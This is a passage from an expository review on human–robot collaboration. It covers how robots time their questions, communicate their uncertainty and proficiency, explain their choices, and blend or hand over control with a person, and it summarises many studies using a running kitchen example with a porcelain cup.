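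Across 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, the cost of this method was on average within 0.07% of the best possible. It was 18% to 31% lower than the cost of three simple rules, such as always asking about the most urgent task. Most of that reduction came from planning when to search and when to ask. Compared with a planner that made these decisions as if each agent had its own person to ask, the method reduced the cost by only 1.1%. In a separate test with larger groups, this reduction grew from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48. A family with three robots may therefore gain little from coordinating the robots' questions, but a warehouse operator who supervises dozens could gain more.

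Wang and colleagues also found that an agent with other work to do should sometimes ask earlier than an idle one, because it can keep working while it waits and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. In the kitchen, the robot could send its question about the porcelain cup to the owner's phone at the start, then put away the mugs while it waits for her reply. It would ask her more often than a robot that looked for the answer first, but the total time and effort could be lower. Asking few questions is therefore not a reliable sign that a robot is using her attention well.

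The model assumes that the person's answers are always correct and that the planner has an accurate figure for how often she is available. When Wang and colleagues set that figure 20 percentage points too low, ignoring the competition for her attention worked slightly better than accounting for it. Robots would have to learn from experience how often their owner is free. She is also likely to be available in stretches, such as an evening at home, which the model does not represent.

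## Telling people what the robot knows and does not know

A robot can ask a sensible question at a good moment and still get a poor answer if the person misunderstands what it needs to learn. Suppose it asks its owner to show it where the porcelain cup goes. She thinks it has trouble gripping the cup, so she demonstrates a careful grasp six times and sets the cup down wherever there is room. Her demonstrations show the robot how to grasp the cup but mislead it about where the cup belongs.

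A demonstration that looks successful can still teach a robot badly. In the simulations of *Training Humans to Teach Robots* (2026), every demonstration completed the task, but differences in path, timing or angle of contact lowered the trained robot's success rate by an average of 70 percentage points. A study with 20 novices then tested guidance in augmented reality, which adds computer graphics to a person's view of the room. The guidance was based on how well robots performed after learning from earlier demonstrations. Robots taught by trained participants had a success rate 63 percentage points higher at moving blocks than robots taught by untrained ones, and 55 points higher at a longer task. Two months later, the trained participants were still better at teaching new tasks. People can evidently learn to teach robots well, but they need to find out what a robot learns from their examples.

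A person who misjudges the robot may also rely on it too little or too much. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) warns that too little trust can lead people to stop using a robot, while too much can lead to accidents. For example, the owner might watch the robot handle every mug, or leave the room while it stacks the porcelain.

Norton, Admoni and colleagues (2021), in *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams*, describe a loop with four stages:

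1. The robot assesses how well it can do the task.
2. It communicates this assessment to the person.
3. The person forms her own understanding of the robot's ability, which shows in what she says or does.
4. The robot observes her and infers what she intends, what she values and what she thinks of its ability.

The robot can then revise its assessment or explain it differently. If the robot warns that it may drop the porcelain cup and the owner starts clearing the shelf, it can infer that she misunderstood and explain that its grip is the problem. Most methods for estimating uncertainty belong to the first stage, and even with a good estimate, communication can fail at any later stage.

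Norton and colleagues define a robot's proficiency by how likely it is to complete a task, how fully, within what time, under what variations in its surroundings, and by what standard. A robot that says "I can put cups away" leaves most of this out. It would be more useful for it to say "I can put away nine mugs out of ten in under a minute each, if there is a hand's width of free space."

The person may be uncertain too. In *Understanding the Uncertainty Loop of Human-Robot Interaction*, Leusmann, Wang and colleagues list six places where uncertainty arises. Three are on the human side, where the person may be unsure what to do, how to express her doubt, or what the robot's signals mean. If the owner hasn't decided where the porcelain cup belongs, even a clear question won't get a reliable answer.

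### Four kinds of message

A robot that reports "low confidence" could mean several things, and each calls for a different response.

| Message | In the kitchen | What the owner can do |
|---|---|---|
| What I am about to do | "I'm going to put this mug on the lower shelf." | Stop it before it moves |
| What I think you want | "I think you want all the handles facing out." | Correct the rule |
| How sure I am | "This cup could go on either shelf." | Settle the doubt |
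| What I am able to do | "I can't hold a rim this thin." | Help, or do it herself |

*A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) surveys the channels robots use to communicate what they know and do not know.

A robot can show what it is about to do by exaggerating its movement towards one shelf and away from the other, though this makes the path longer. Lights on the arm can show its status to someone supervising several robots, but she has to learn what the colours mean. Augmented reality can show more than lights can. *Visualizing Impedance Control in Augmented Reality for Teleoperation* (2026) studied arms that behave as if a spring connected them to an invisible target position, so they push harder the further they are from it. Displaying the target helped 17 users finish lifting tasks 24% faster, probably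 because they could judge the force better. It made no difference when they slid objects, so the extra graphics are worth having only when they show something the person needs to know.

The robot's estimate of what a person wants is more abstract. In one method in the review, a car that has learned a driver's preferences plays videos of itself merging directly in front of other cars to show that it has learned to drive aggressively. But a viewer may conclude that it has only learned a preference for changing lanes. Speech is more direct, but listeners can read emotions into a robot's tone. Listeners also spotted errors in a robot's policy more accurately after short, focused statements than after long explanations.

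Touch works well for signalling uncertainty because the person does not have to be looking at the robot. One system vibrated a wristband whenever the robot was unsure of its next action, so the teacher knew when to help but not what the problem was. Teams did better when augmented reality also showed what the robot had learned than with either the wristband or augmented reality alone. Another system inflated pads around whichever joint the robot did not know how to move. This signal is more specific, but it works only while the person is holding the arm.

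A robot can show that it is unable to do something by acting out the attempt, for example by repeatedly starting to lift an object that is too heavy. But its owner might mistake this for indecision and tell the robot to go ahead.

### What people learn from watching

Habibian and colleagues distinguish these explicit signals from implicit communication, in which people learn about the robot by watching it. A teacher who has to correct the same movement twice can infer that the first correction did not work. People can also learn from the robot's questions. If the robot proposes two movements that both pick up the mug by the handle but end on different shelves, the owner can see that it knows how to grasp the mug but not where to put it.

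A robot that asks its owner fewer questions saves her time, but she also sees less of what it has learned. She may therefore be less prepared when it does need her help.

Explicit signals can come from a policy that engineers built to be readable, such as a decision tree, or from a second program that analyses an ordinary neural network after training. This program can, for instance, find the moments when a wrong action would do the most damage and show what the robot would do then. A person who sees only a few of these moments may miss a fault, but seeing many may overwhelm them.

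The review finds three benefits across earlier studies: people teach better, they trust the robot more, and person and robot adapt to each other. In its example of mutual adaptation, a robot holds the base of a chair while a person attaches the legs, and once the robot has learned to attach them, the two can swap roles. The evidence on trust is harder to interpret because some researchers measure trust with questionnaires, while others count how often a person intervenes. An owner who stops intervening may trust the robot or may be distracted. Higher trust is also an improvement only if the robot is reliable enough to justify it.

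Habibian and colleagues also had 12 people teach a real arm to assemble a chair under three conditions. In one, the robot communicated only through its behaviour. In the other two, it also conveyed what it had learned, either on a screen or through AR and a vibrating wristband. Participants' ratings of how quickly the robot had learned and how much they trusted it differed significantly between the conditions, though the result for trust only just reached significance. The researchers conclude that communicating what the robot had learned improved the interaction.

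### Gestures that people misread

Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz (2010), in *Transparent Active Learning for Robots*, tested whether Simon, the humanoid robot that learned arrangements of paper shapes, could ask its questions without words. After each example, Simon pointed at one of the two shapes in front of it, looked at a group of other shapes, and lit up its ears in a colour. When it pointed at the lower shape and looked at the small circles while its ears were red, it was asking, "Can we put the small red circle here?" When a teacher tested Simon, it shrugged if it was unsure of the answer.

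In this pilot study, nine people each taught Simon four concepts. Seven saw the gestures, and five of them did not realise Simon was asking for a particular example. Some thought it was pointing out a relevant shape, or that its red ears meant it was angry.

| Teachers | Number | Accuracy of what Simon learned | Average teaching time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understood the questions | 2 | 93.75% | 20.3 minutes |
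| Saw the gestures but misread them | 5 | 70.76% | 31.9 minutes |
| Saw neither the questions nor the shrug | 2 | 79.52% | 24.6 minutes |

Misreading Simon's gestures may have been worse than never seeing them. Teachers who misread them gave examples that taught Simon nothing new 30% of the time, compared with 16% for those who never saw them. Chao and colleagues suspect that the shrugs made people think Simon was keeping track of the examples, so they stopped keeping track themselves. The gap in accuracy between these two groups is uncertain because none of the differences is statistically significant and the paper's text gives 70.76% as the average for all seven teachers who did not use the questions.

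Even the two teachers who understood Simon wanted a more active role in the lessons. One followed every request and taught all four concepts perfectly, but still added examples of his own in case Simon had missed something. The other thought Simon's questions were inefficient and wanted to "disobey" them, but sometimes gave in out of pity. The teachers who had received no questions, however, wished that Simon could ask some or that they could find out what it didn't understand. A robot may therefore need to let its teacher lead some of the time, even when its own questions would be more efficient.

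### Showing doubt through movement

A robot arm without a face or a voice can still move as if it were unsure. Hough and Schlangen (2017), in *It's Not What You Do, It's How You Do It*, built an arm that picked up puzzle pieces in response to spoken instructions. When it was less confident about which piece the speaker meant, it moved more slowly and waited longer above the piece before grabbing it:

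waiting time = 3 seconds × (1 − confidence)

Confidence here is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely pieces. If these are 0.62 and 0.38, the gap is 0.24 and the arm waits about 2.3 seconds. If they are 0.95 and 0.05, it waits 0.3 seconds. The pause gives the speaker time to object, and it is longer when an objection is more likely.

Eleven people watched videos of this arm and of a version that always moved at the same speed and waited 1.5 seconds. Both versions changed course if the speaker corrected them. After each piece, the viewers rated how confident the robot seemed. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.726 with the robot's internal confidence for the arm that varied its movement, and 0.398 for the one that did not. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means that they are unrelated.) With both versions, viewers were good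 at judging how well the robot had understood the instructions, because they could see it change course.

This is reasonable evidence that people can perceive degrees of doubt in a movement. However, the 88 ratings per version came from the same 11 people watching eight clips, so they are weaker evidence than 88 independent ratings would be. The experiment also does not show that the viewers would have given the robot better help, because they only watched.

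Hesitant movement does not show what the robot is unsure about, and viewers may mistake it for something else. Bector, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Uncertainty*, showed 55 people four animations of an arm approaching an object. The hesitant arm paused five times and backed away slowly three times. The fearful one backed away abruptly and shivered. Thirty-four viewers recognised the hesitant movement, but 14 thought it was fearful. In their scheme, hesitance stands for conflicting information and fear for possible danger. A quarter of owners might therefore look for a hazard when the robot only needs to be told which shelf to use.

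Bector and colleagues also changed one feature of the movement at a time. People judged, by 54 to one, that an arm that backed away five times was more hesitant than one that backed away once. Longer pauses and a slower approach also signalled more doubt, while tilting the gripper made little difference. However, a robot that backs away five times while holding a porcelain cup takes longer and has more chances to knock something over.

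People can respond more easily when a robot tells them the cause of its doubt. In a field study, *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025), a street robot stopped and showed on a screen what it was unsure about, such as a pile of leaves and a puddle. Groups of passers-by often laughed, but 23 people spoke to the robot, often to say that it was safe to continue, and four cleared the path. A hidden operator made the robot move again, so the study shows that strangers will help but not that a robot could use their advice. People may also need to know what a robot can do, since these passers-by may not have known how deep a puddle it could cross.

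### Robots that explain their choices

*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) tested whether robots' explanations help the robots learn, as well as helping people understand them. In a computer game, a player commands three robot scouts that must cross an unknown map. Only the player knows how much each of four goals matters: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring and collecting resources. The scouts propose routes and infer the player's priorities from which ones the player accepts or rejects.

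The researchers randomly assigned 135 people to three groups of 45. The first group saw only the proposed routes. The second also got a brief reason for each route, such as that it was among the best for saving time. The third got a full explanation, which added what the route would sacrifice and the scouts' current estimate of each goal's importance.

To measure how well the scouts had learned the person's priorities, Yuan and colleagues used Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings pair by pair:

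τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Four goals make six pairs. If the scouts order five correctly and one incorrectly, τ is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Average τ was 0.2 without explanations, 0.4 with brief ones and 0.5 with full ones, which means about 60%, 70% and 75% of pairs were in the right order, ignoring ties. The scouts used the same learning method in every group, so the improvement must have come from better feedback.

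Full explanations did not significantly change what the scouts learned compared with brief ones. But people who got full explanations were the best at estimating the scouts' current beliefs, and significantly better than those who got brief ones. People who saw only the scouts' routes did not get better at this during the game, so watching the robots was not enough. Yuan and colleagues suggest that people could not use their better understanding because they could only accept or reject, or because the game already demanded too much attention. If the first reason is right, a robot that explains its trade-offs should also let its owner reply with more than yes or no.

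Trust did not differ significantly between the groups. The scouts always reached their destination and were unlikely to make a catastrophic mistake, so people had little reason to distrust them. The game also gave each player exact priorities, whereas an owner may not know how much she values a tidy shelf compared with a quick job.

A robot may also need to explain a plan that depends on both partners. In *Multi-Agent Strategy Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Pandya, Zhao and colleagues (2023) studied a maze in which one player had to stand on a button to open a door while the other fetched a treasure. Their program grouped recorded games by strategy and found each strategy's landmarks, the situations that occurred in every game using that strategy. A language model then described how to get from each landmark to the next.

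The analysis used data from 43 of the 49 people recruited. In the maze, people who saw landmarks, either as images or as pauses in a video, finished their first game significantly faster than those who got no explanation. An ordinary video of the strategy gave no significant improvement. In a simpler game, where the players only had to avoid collisions, all three kinds of explanation helped. Landmarks therefore seem most useful when the partners depend on each other.

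People who got landmark explanations also tried more strategies, though this is partly because the robot suggested a new one each time. The explanations did not help them work with a new robot that did not reveal its strategy. By then, everyone had practised in the same maze four times, which may have been enough for them to adapt without explanations.

### Turning a number into a message

The owner can't tell from "Confidence 0.62" what the number refers to or what she could do about it. The robot could base any of the messages below on that same number.

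| What has a probability of 0.62 | A more useful message |
|---|---|
| She wants the mug on the lower shelf | "This mug could go on the lower or the upper shelf. Is it for every day or for guests?" |
| The robot can place the cup without tipping it | "I placed 31 of the last 50 thin cups without tipping them. Could you do this one?" |
| The object behind the jug is a glass | "That's either a glass or the porcelain cup. If you move the jug, I can check." |

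To write the first message, the robot has to find out what would decide between the two shelves. Suppose it thinks that there is a 60% chance that the mug is for everyday use. If so, the lower shelf is right with probability 0.95, and if the mug is for guests, with probability 0.125. Together these give

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.62

If the person answers "every day", the probability of the lower shelf would rise to 0.95, and if they answer "guests", the probability of the upper shelf would rise to 0.875. If knowing the mug's colour would only change the lower shelf's probability from 0.62 to 0.60 or 0.64, the robot should not mention colour. UPS already asks clarifying questions when several options remain, but asking about the fact that decides between them may also teach the robot a rule for other mugs.

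The robot should name only facts that its calculation depends on. A language model could easily write a plausible sentence about guests for a robot that had based its choice on colour. The owner would then answer a question that made no difference and think she had taught the robot something.

### When messages mislead

A robot can communicate too much. If it speaks for four seconds about each of 200 cups, the owner listens for over 13 minutes, even if the robot is unsure about only five. Habibian and colleagues cite evidence that denser information can improve people's awareness of the situation but takes more mental effort. Badly combined channels can also confuse people and reduce their trust. The robot would demand much less of the owner's attention if it used a light for routine status and spoke only about the five doubtful cups.

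Stated confidence can also be wrong. Suppose a robot says it is 90% sure about each of 100 mugs but gets only 70 right. An owner who checks only when the robot is less than 80% sure would miss all 30 mistakes. If the robot instead says 80% for every mug and gets 80 right, its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but the owner still can't tell which 20 mugs to check.

The way a robot speaks can mislead people even when it doesn't state a numerical confidence level. In *Sense and Sensibility* (2025), a study with high-school students, researchers made a robot seem certain by speeding up its speech by 10%, and uncertain by slowing its speech by 10% and adding pauses and facial expressions. They could use either manner with a right or wrong answer. Unless engineers tie a robot's manner to its measured error rate, people may not be able to judge its reliability from how it speaks.

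Even accurate confidence reports may not improve people's decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people accepted an AI system's advice more often when it displayed high confidence, but did not make better decisions, because they struggled with the same cases as the system. This suggests that a household robot's reports of doubt should help most when its owner can resolve the doubt. She probably knows which shelf she wants, but she may be no better than the robot at predicting whether its gripper will hold a thin rim.

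In the same paper, explanations led people to accept more of a system's recommendations but did not improve results beyond what confidence scores alone achieved. A robot that says "I left the handle facing out, as you asked" may reassure its owner with a true statement even though the porcelain cup is at the bottom of the stack. Cautious wording led people to accept fewer answers, but did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

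Researchers can detect this by measuring people's confidence in a robot separately from their understanding of it. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026) asks people whether they are confident that the robot will succeed and whether they have enough information to judge. Both answers are opinions, so a stricter check is to have people predict which cups the robot will misplace. If an explanation makes the owner more confident but doesn't improve her predictions, it hasn't helped her understand the robot.

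## Sharing control and handing it over

An owner who understands why the robot is uncertain may still have to help it move the cup. She and the robot can combine their commands at every moment, take turns in control, or each handle a different part of the task. *Shared Control/Autonomy* (Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, 2026) reviews 195 papers from 2020 to 2024 and counts the techniques they used, with some papers using more than one.

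| Arrangement | In the kitchen | How it can fail | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blending | She pushes the joystick while the robot adds a movement towards the shelf it thinks she wants | The robot pulls towards the wrong shelf | 32 |
| Taking turns ("traded control") | The robot carries the cup to the cupboard, and she steers the last few centimetres | Control changes hands at a bad moment | 12 |
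| Dividing the task ("divisible control") | She decides where the cup goes, and the robot keeps it upright | One does what the other wanted to do | 10 |

There are many papers on these methods, but the evidence for them is limited. Of the 195 papers, 41 report studies with fewer than two participants. Among studies with more than two, the median was ten, and most experiments lasted less than an hour.

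### Blending two commands

The usual formula for blending is

u = (1 − b) × human command + b × robot command

where u is the movement the arm makes and b is the robot's share of control. At b = 0 the person steers alone, and at b = 1 the robot does. Many systems let b rise with the robot's confidence in the person's goal. The robot then stays out of the way while it is guessing and does more of the precise work once her goal is clear.

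Suppose the owner wants the porcelain cup on the upper shelf and pushes the joystick to raise it at 4 cm per second. The robot is 80% sure that she wants the lower shelf, so it sets b to 0.8 and tries to lower the cup at 3 cm per second. The result is

0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × (−3) = −1.6

The cup sinks at 1.6 cm per second while she is steering it upward. She can't raise it if the joystick's limit is 10 cm per second, because she would have to command more than 12.

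The robot can revise its guess as she pushes. If an upward push is four times as likely when she wants the upper shelf, one push takes its confidence that she wants the lower shelf from 80% to 50%, and the cup begins to rise. But suppose the robot starts at 98%, perhaps because every cup in its recordings went on the lower shelf. Three pushes take it to 92%, then 75%, then 43%, so the cup keeps sinking until the third push.

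In *Adaptive Shared Control with Human Intention Estimation for Human Agent Collaboration*, Amirshirzad, Ugur and colleagues gave the robot less control when its predictions of the person's path were more spread out. In their simulation, an operator and a program together drove a wheeled robot between obstacles. The program had learned three routes from demonstrations. Where the routes met, it could not predict which one the operator would take, so the operator's share of control rose. This works well for choices that appear in the demonstrations. But if the demonstrations all agree, the predictions are close together and the robot takes most of the control, even when the operator wants something else.

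Blending can also fail when both commands are good. If a glass is in the way and the owner steers left around it while the robot steers right, weighting the two commands equally cancels the sideways movement and the cup goes straight into the glass.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, tried a rule that depends on agreement between the two commands:

b = 1 / (1 + e^(−6 cos θ))

Here θ is the angle between the direction the person commands and the direction the robot's policy proposes. The value of b is 0.998 when the two directions are the same, 0.5 when they are at right angles and 0.002 when they are opposite. In the example with the two shelves, the owner would have almost complete control and the cup would rise at nearly 4 cm per second, even though the robot was still confident in the wrong shelf. The robot would also obey her if she knocked the joystick by accident while its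 own choice was right, so the rule suits tasks in which the robot is more likely to be wrong than she is.

They tested three rules with a pretrained vision-language-action policy on ten simulated tasks in which they had changed the objects, their positions or the goal. The policy had full control whenever the operator gave no command.

| | Success | Average time | Steps with human input |
|---|---|---|---|
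| Policy alone | 15.0% | 30.7 s | 0% |
| Equal weights | 92.6% | 11.1 s | 10.8% |
| Person takes over completely | 93.2% | 13.2 s | 11.7% |
| Weight follows agreement | 97.4% | 13.0 s | 30.0% |
| Teleoperation only | 98.8% | 46.0 s | 100% |

A little human input evidently helped a policy succeed when it usually failed alone. The differences between the three rules are less informative because one person did all the steering, using a keyboard for the first two rules and a gamepad for the third. Teleoperation was also slow partly because depth is hard to judge on a screen. On a real arm, blending was significantly faster than teleoperation in only one of three tasks.

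The gripper followed a separate rule under which either the owner or the policy could close it, and a command to close overrode a command to open. This makes the arm less likely to drop a cup, but the owner could not open the gripper while the policy was commanding it to close.

### Steering a generative policy

Researchers in shared control first used generative models to translate joystick inputs into joint movements. Hagenow and colleagues report that people can now also steer generative robot policies with language or by acting directly on the movements these policies produce, though they say this work is not yet mature. Only three papers in their structured review used large language models, all from 2024.

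Some methods use a person's input while the policy is still generating a movement. With Inference-Time Policy Steering (ITPS), a person draws a path or nudges the arm, and the policy favours movements that match this input. This can avoid the collision with the glass, because the policy chooses one complete path around it instead of averaging two.

Zhou and colleagues compared this approach with blending after the policy has chosen its action. They used a policy that already completed 91.3% of the simulated subtasks it attempted. With ITPS the figure fell to 89.4%, and with DynaGuide, which steers the policy towards predicted outcomes, to 85.6%. Blending by agreement raised it to 94.9%. They argue that a strong policy makes few mistakes, so a steering signal that doesn't match those mistakes mostly disturbs movements that were already right.

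The comparison is not quite fair, because the person gave input on 13.7% of steps with blending, 6.7% with ITPS and none with DynaGuide. It is also small, with blending completing all five subtasks in 23 of 30 sequences and the policy alone in 19.

### A joystick with too few directions

Blending depends on the robot understanding the person's command correctly, but a program that translates joystick inputs into joint movements can misinterpret them. In *Conformalized Teleoperation*, Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024) developed a way for this program to detect when it may have done so.

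1. A neural network receives the arm's position and the joystick input, and predicts the speed the person intends for each joint.
2. For each joint, it also predicts a lower and an upper quantile. With a target of 90% coverage, the intended speed should fall below the lower one 5% of the time and above the upper one 5% of the time.
3. The robot compares these limits with the speeds a particular user really wanted, and stretches or shrinks them with a common factor.
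4. It combines the widths for all the joints into one number, and flags the input if this exceeds a limit.

The network learns the quantiles by minimizing a penalty called the pinball loss. For the upper quantile, each unit by which the true speed exceeds the estimate adds 0.95 to the loss, and each unit by which it falls below the estimate adds 0.05. The estimate therefore settles where only about one speed in 20 is higher.

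For the third step, suppose the network predicts 10 degrees per second for the wrist, with limits of 8 and 13, but the user wanted 16. The upper limit was 3 above the prediction and needed to be 6 above, so this case requires a factor of 2. The robot records the largest factor required by any joint in each case, then uses a factor large enough for about 90% of the cases. With a factor of 2, the next interval around the same prediction runs from 6 to 16. As in quantile tracking, the robot keeps adjusting the intervals after later misses and hits.

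The table shows how often the intervals contained the intended movement of a real seven-joint arm.

| Task and user | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Grasping a mug by its lip | 52.7% | 92.6% |
| Reaching for an object by a direct path | 82.1% | 91.9% |
| Reaching for it by a very roundabout path | 68.8% | 90.2% |

In the mug task, half of the 14 training demonstrations grasped the mug by the lip and half by the handle. The robot flagged its inputs mainly at the start and near the mug, where the two kinds of grasp differed. Errors were also larger at flagged inputs. In a version of the reaching task with imprecise demonstrations, the average error was 0.014 at flagged inputs and 0.006 elsewhere.

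This is an early result. Researchers supplied most of the data, including the data for the "new" users in the table, and a program computed the joystick inputs from recorded movements. When three people who were new to this kind of teleoperation chose the inputs themselves, coverage was below 10% before calibration. Calibration raised coverage, but not to 90% within the short recording.

The method also requires the intended speed of every joint after each step. A person with only a joystick can't provide that, which is why she needs the program. ConformalDAgger, the successor from the same group, works with occasional feedback, but the person then has to demonstrate full actions. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their flags don't distinguish a difference in preference from imprecise control, and they leave open what the robot should do after raising one.

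### When letting go is evidence

A person who can see the robot's guess may use the joystick differently. Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy*, measured this change and then built it into the robot's learning rule.

In an online study, 25 people watched an animated arm start to move and then chose whether to correct it or let it continue. In a second study, ten people steered a real arm with a gamepad. Participants in both studies worked with and without a display of the probability the robot assigned to each possible goal. With the display, online participants let the robot continue significantly more often, and those steering the real arm gave significantly less input.

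Hoegerman and colleagues conclude that people step in more when the displayed guess is wrong and hand over more control when it is right. Their reported statistical tests compare total input, so the tests support the second claim better than the first.

Their learning rule assumes that people prefer actions with a low cost. Without a display, the cost of an action is

Q = distance to the goal afterwards − distance now + effort

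With a display, it becomes

Q = distance to the goal afterwards − distance now + (displayed probability of that goal) × effort

Effort therefore gets little weight when the robot seems to have the wrong goal and more when it seems to have the right one. Suppose the display gives the lower shelf 80% and the upper shelf 20%, and a push moves the cup by one unit at an effort of one. If the owner wants the upper shelf, pushing up has a cost of −1 + 0.2 = −0.8, compared with zero for letting go. If the robot is right and she wants the lower shelf, pushing down has a cost of −1 + 0.8 = −0.2, so she has little reason to push and is more likely to let go.

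If she can push up, push down or let go, and the probability of each action is proportional to e^(−2Q), letting go raises the probability that she wants the lower shelf from 80% to 91%. Without the display, a useful push has a Q of −1 + 1 = 0, the same as letting go, whichever shelf she wants. Letting go is then no evidence of which one she wants, and the probability stays at 80%.

This calculation takes into account the other actions she could have taken. The paper's own update uses a shortcut based only on the cost of the action she took. Letting go has zero cost for every goal, so under the shortcut it leaves the robot's belief unchanged. In the paper's system, letting go affects the blending instead. The robot's share b rises by a small step at each moment she leaves the joystick alone, and falls when she uses it.

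Twelve people then used a real robot arm to fetch salt or pepper, bring a can to a mug, and put a spoon or fork beside a plate. They tried an established method without a display, the same method with a display, and the new method. With the new method, they gave significantly less input in all three tasks and rated the robot higher for control, assistance, prediction and adaptation. The new method changed both the learning rule and the blending, so the study does not show how much each contributed.

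As with EIL, an owner who is on the phone would mislead the robot, and here she would also hand it control.

### A procedure for handoffs

When control passes completely from one side to the other, the change itself can cause a failure. A careful handoff to the owner would have four steps:

1. The robot warns her that it will need her, and keeps the cup still or slows down.
2. It shows her what it is holding, what it was about to do and where it is in doubt.
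3. She confirms that she is ready, and the robot signals that she has control.
4. They agree on what will end her turn, and the robot tells her before it takes over again.

The evidence for these steps is uneven and comes from separate studies. Hagenow and colleagues recommend warning people whenever a robot is about to take or return control, but this is advice, not an experimental result. The alerts from the four-legged Spot robot reduced its operators' workload, but they came when it already needed help. Matsumoto and Riek (2022), in *Shared Control in Human Robot Teaming*, point out that emergency department staff may be interrupted every four minutes, and call for research on how robots can help people resume a task. They add that the signal has to suit the setting, because a sound that may be fine for a biologist working alone with an underwater robot could disturb a doctor who is talking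 to a patient.

In the study by Hoegerman and colleagues, people who saw a display of the robot's guess needed less input to correct the robot, which supports the second step. However, they were already at the controls, and someone who comes in from another room has more to catch up on.

The danger of skipping the third step is clearest with robot hands. In *Hand-in-the-Loop*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied a robot with two arms and two 21-joint hands, which a person corrects by wearing motion-tracking gloves. In an ordinary takeover, the robot's hand immediately copies the person's. If the person's hand is relaxed while the robot's is gripping a tool, the robot's fingers spring open. The researchers call this a "gesture jump".

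Their remedy is to copy only how her hand moves after the takeover. In simplified form,

new robot position = robot position at takeover + change in her hand since takeover

If the robot's finger is bent by 60 degrees and hers by 10, direct copying would open the robot's finger by 50 degrees. With the new method, the robot's finger stays still until she moves hers, and bending her finger by another 5 degrees bends the robot's to 65. The full method tracks her fingertips and chooses joint angles that also preserve a pinch and prevent the robot's fingers from colliding.

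On a task with a bread clip, this method reduced the sudden change in the command by 99.8%. Across 30 takeovers per task, direct copying often made the robot drop a tool or release a drill's trigger, while the new method kept the grip stable in nearly all cases. But when people began a task already in control, they pressed the drill's trigger successfully in eight of ten trials with the new method and in all ten with direct copying.

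Smooth takeovers may also give the robot better training data. Li and colleagues retrained a policy with one extra hour of data, varying the kind of data, and tested each resulting policy ten times on each of three long tasks. Policies that learned from corrections did 19% better on average than those that learned from ordinary teleoperation. The best results generally came from corrections in which the person adjusted the robot's movement rather than replacing it. The researchers suggest that such data stays closer to what the policy does by itself.

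These experiments tested whether the movement was continuous, not whether the person knew she was in control. A pedal or button, such as the foot pedals in this study, determines when her turn begins but does not ensure that she understands the situation.

The fourth step is easy to neglect. In SAPS, the policy regains full control as soon as the person's command falls almost to zero. If the owner stops for a second to check the gap between two glasses, the robot resumes its old plan. The gradual change of b in the method of Hoegerman and colleagues gives her more time to object, and LazyDAgger's separate thresholds prevent rapid switching. Flip-Team, from *Demo - Shared Autonomy*, passes control from machine to person only if

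expected cost under the machine − expected cost under the person > switching penalty

Handing over control would reduce the cost from 12 to 9, but this gain of 3 is smaller than the penalty of 5 for switching, so the machine keeps control.

A fixed agreement about who has control may not last through a whole task. *CMU Study Shows How Blind People Share Control With Robots* (Lindahl, 2026) reports that blind museum visitors kept switching between following a robotic guide and acting for themselves. Zhao's dissertation, *Integrating Learning and Collaboration for Human-Robot Alignment*, includes methods in which robots "negotiate control handoffs through shared-control interaction mechanisms", but its abstract gives no results for them. In the kitchen, negotiation could let the owner answer a request with "put it down first" or "I'll only do the last bit", whereas with a simple alert she could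 only take the joystick or ignore the alert.

### Dividing the work

A person and a robot need fewer handoffs if each does a separate part of the work. Some systems divide a single movement. In examples from the review by Hagenow and colleagues, a person steers an arm while the robot moves the camera or controls the force. Other systems divide the task itself, and the robot then has to adapt to how its partner likes to work.

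In *Coordination With Humans Via Strategy Matching*, Zhao, Simmons and Admoni (2022) used hidden Markov models to identify the strategies of two-person teams without a list prepared in advance. These models treat a series of visible actions as the result of a few underlying states that can't be observed directly. The researchers then trained a policy for each strategy and combined the policies so that the robot could adapt to a new partner.

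For example, suppose a robot and its owner are putting away dishes in a kitchen. They could follow a strategy where she does the glasses and the robot does the mugs, or one where both take whatever is nearest. She picks up a glass with probability 0.8 under the first strategy and 0.4 under the second. If the two strategies start out equally likely and she picks up three glasses in a row, the first becomes eight times as likely as the second, which gives it a probability of about 89%. The robot should then leave the glasses to her, even if it could put them away faster.

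A robot can't infer from the strategy alone how much of the work its owner wants to do herself. Matsumoto and Riek describe studies in which people did not prefer the more autonomous robot even though they acknowledged it performed better. Participants in one study of robots that help people eat preferred less robot autonomy, while those in another preferred more. A robot that always minimizes its owner's work could therefore take over jobs she wanted to keep.

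In a 2023 study, *Learning Human Contribution Preferences in Collaborative Human-Robot Tasks*, the same three researchers treated such wishes as limits on what each partner contributes. The robot learned its partner's limits while the two cleared away clutter together. For example, an owner may want to put away at least three of 12 items but no more than five, so the robot should neither put away all 12 nor leave her eight.

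All the partners were simulated, and the method improved the team's performance over the alternatives with only some of them. This may be because behaviour doesn't always reveal a limit. If the owner stops after four cups, she may have done as much as she wanted, or the phone may have rung. MICoBot avoids some of this ambiguity because people can state what they want to do, although they have to interrupt their work to discuss it.

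A person's wishes may also change in response to the robot. Hagenow and colleagues give the example of a robot that makes good coffee and terrible tea, whose owner may start to drink more coffee. If the robot learned her preferences only from her behaviour, it would conclude that she prefers coffee and might never ask her to teach it to make tea.

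## Testing whether the robot's participation helps

If a test counted only the drinks an owner ordered, the robot that makes good coffee and terrible tea could get full marks if its owner ordered only coffee. Engineers should fix the list of tasks before the test starts. In the kitchen, the list might cover 200 cups, some of them porcelain, with a mix of clear and ambiguous instructions. The owner writes down in advance where she wants each cup, so nobody has to decide afterwards whether the robot was right.

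### What to measure

No single measure is enough, because a poor robot can score well on any one of them.

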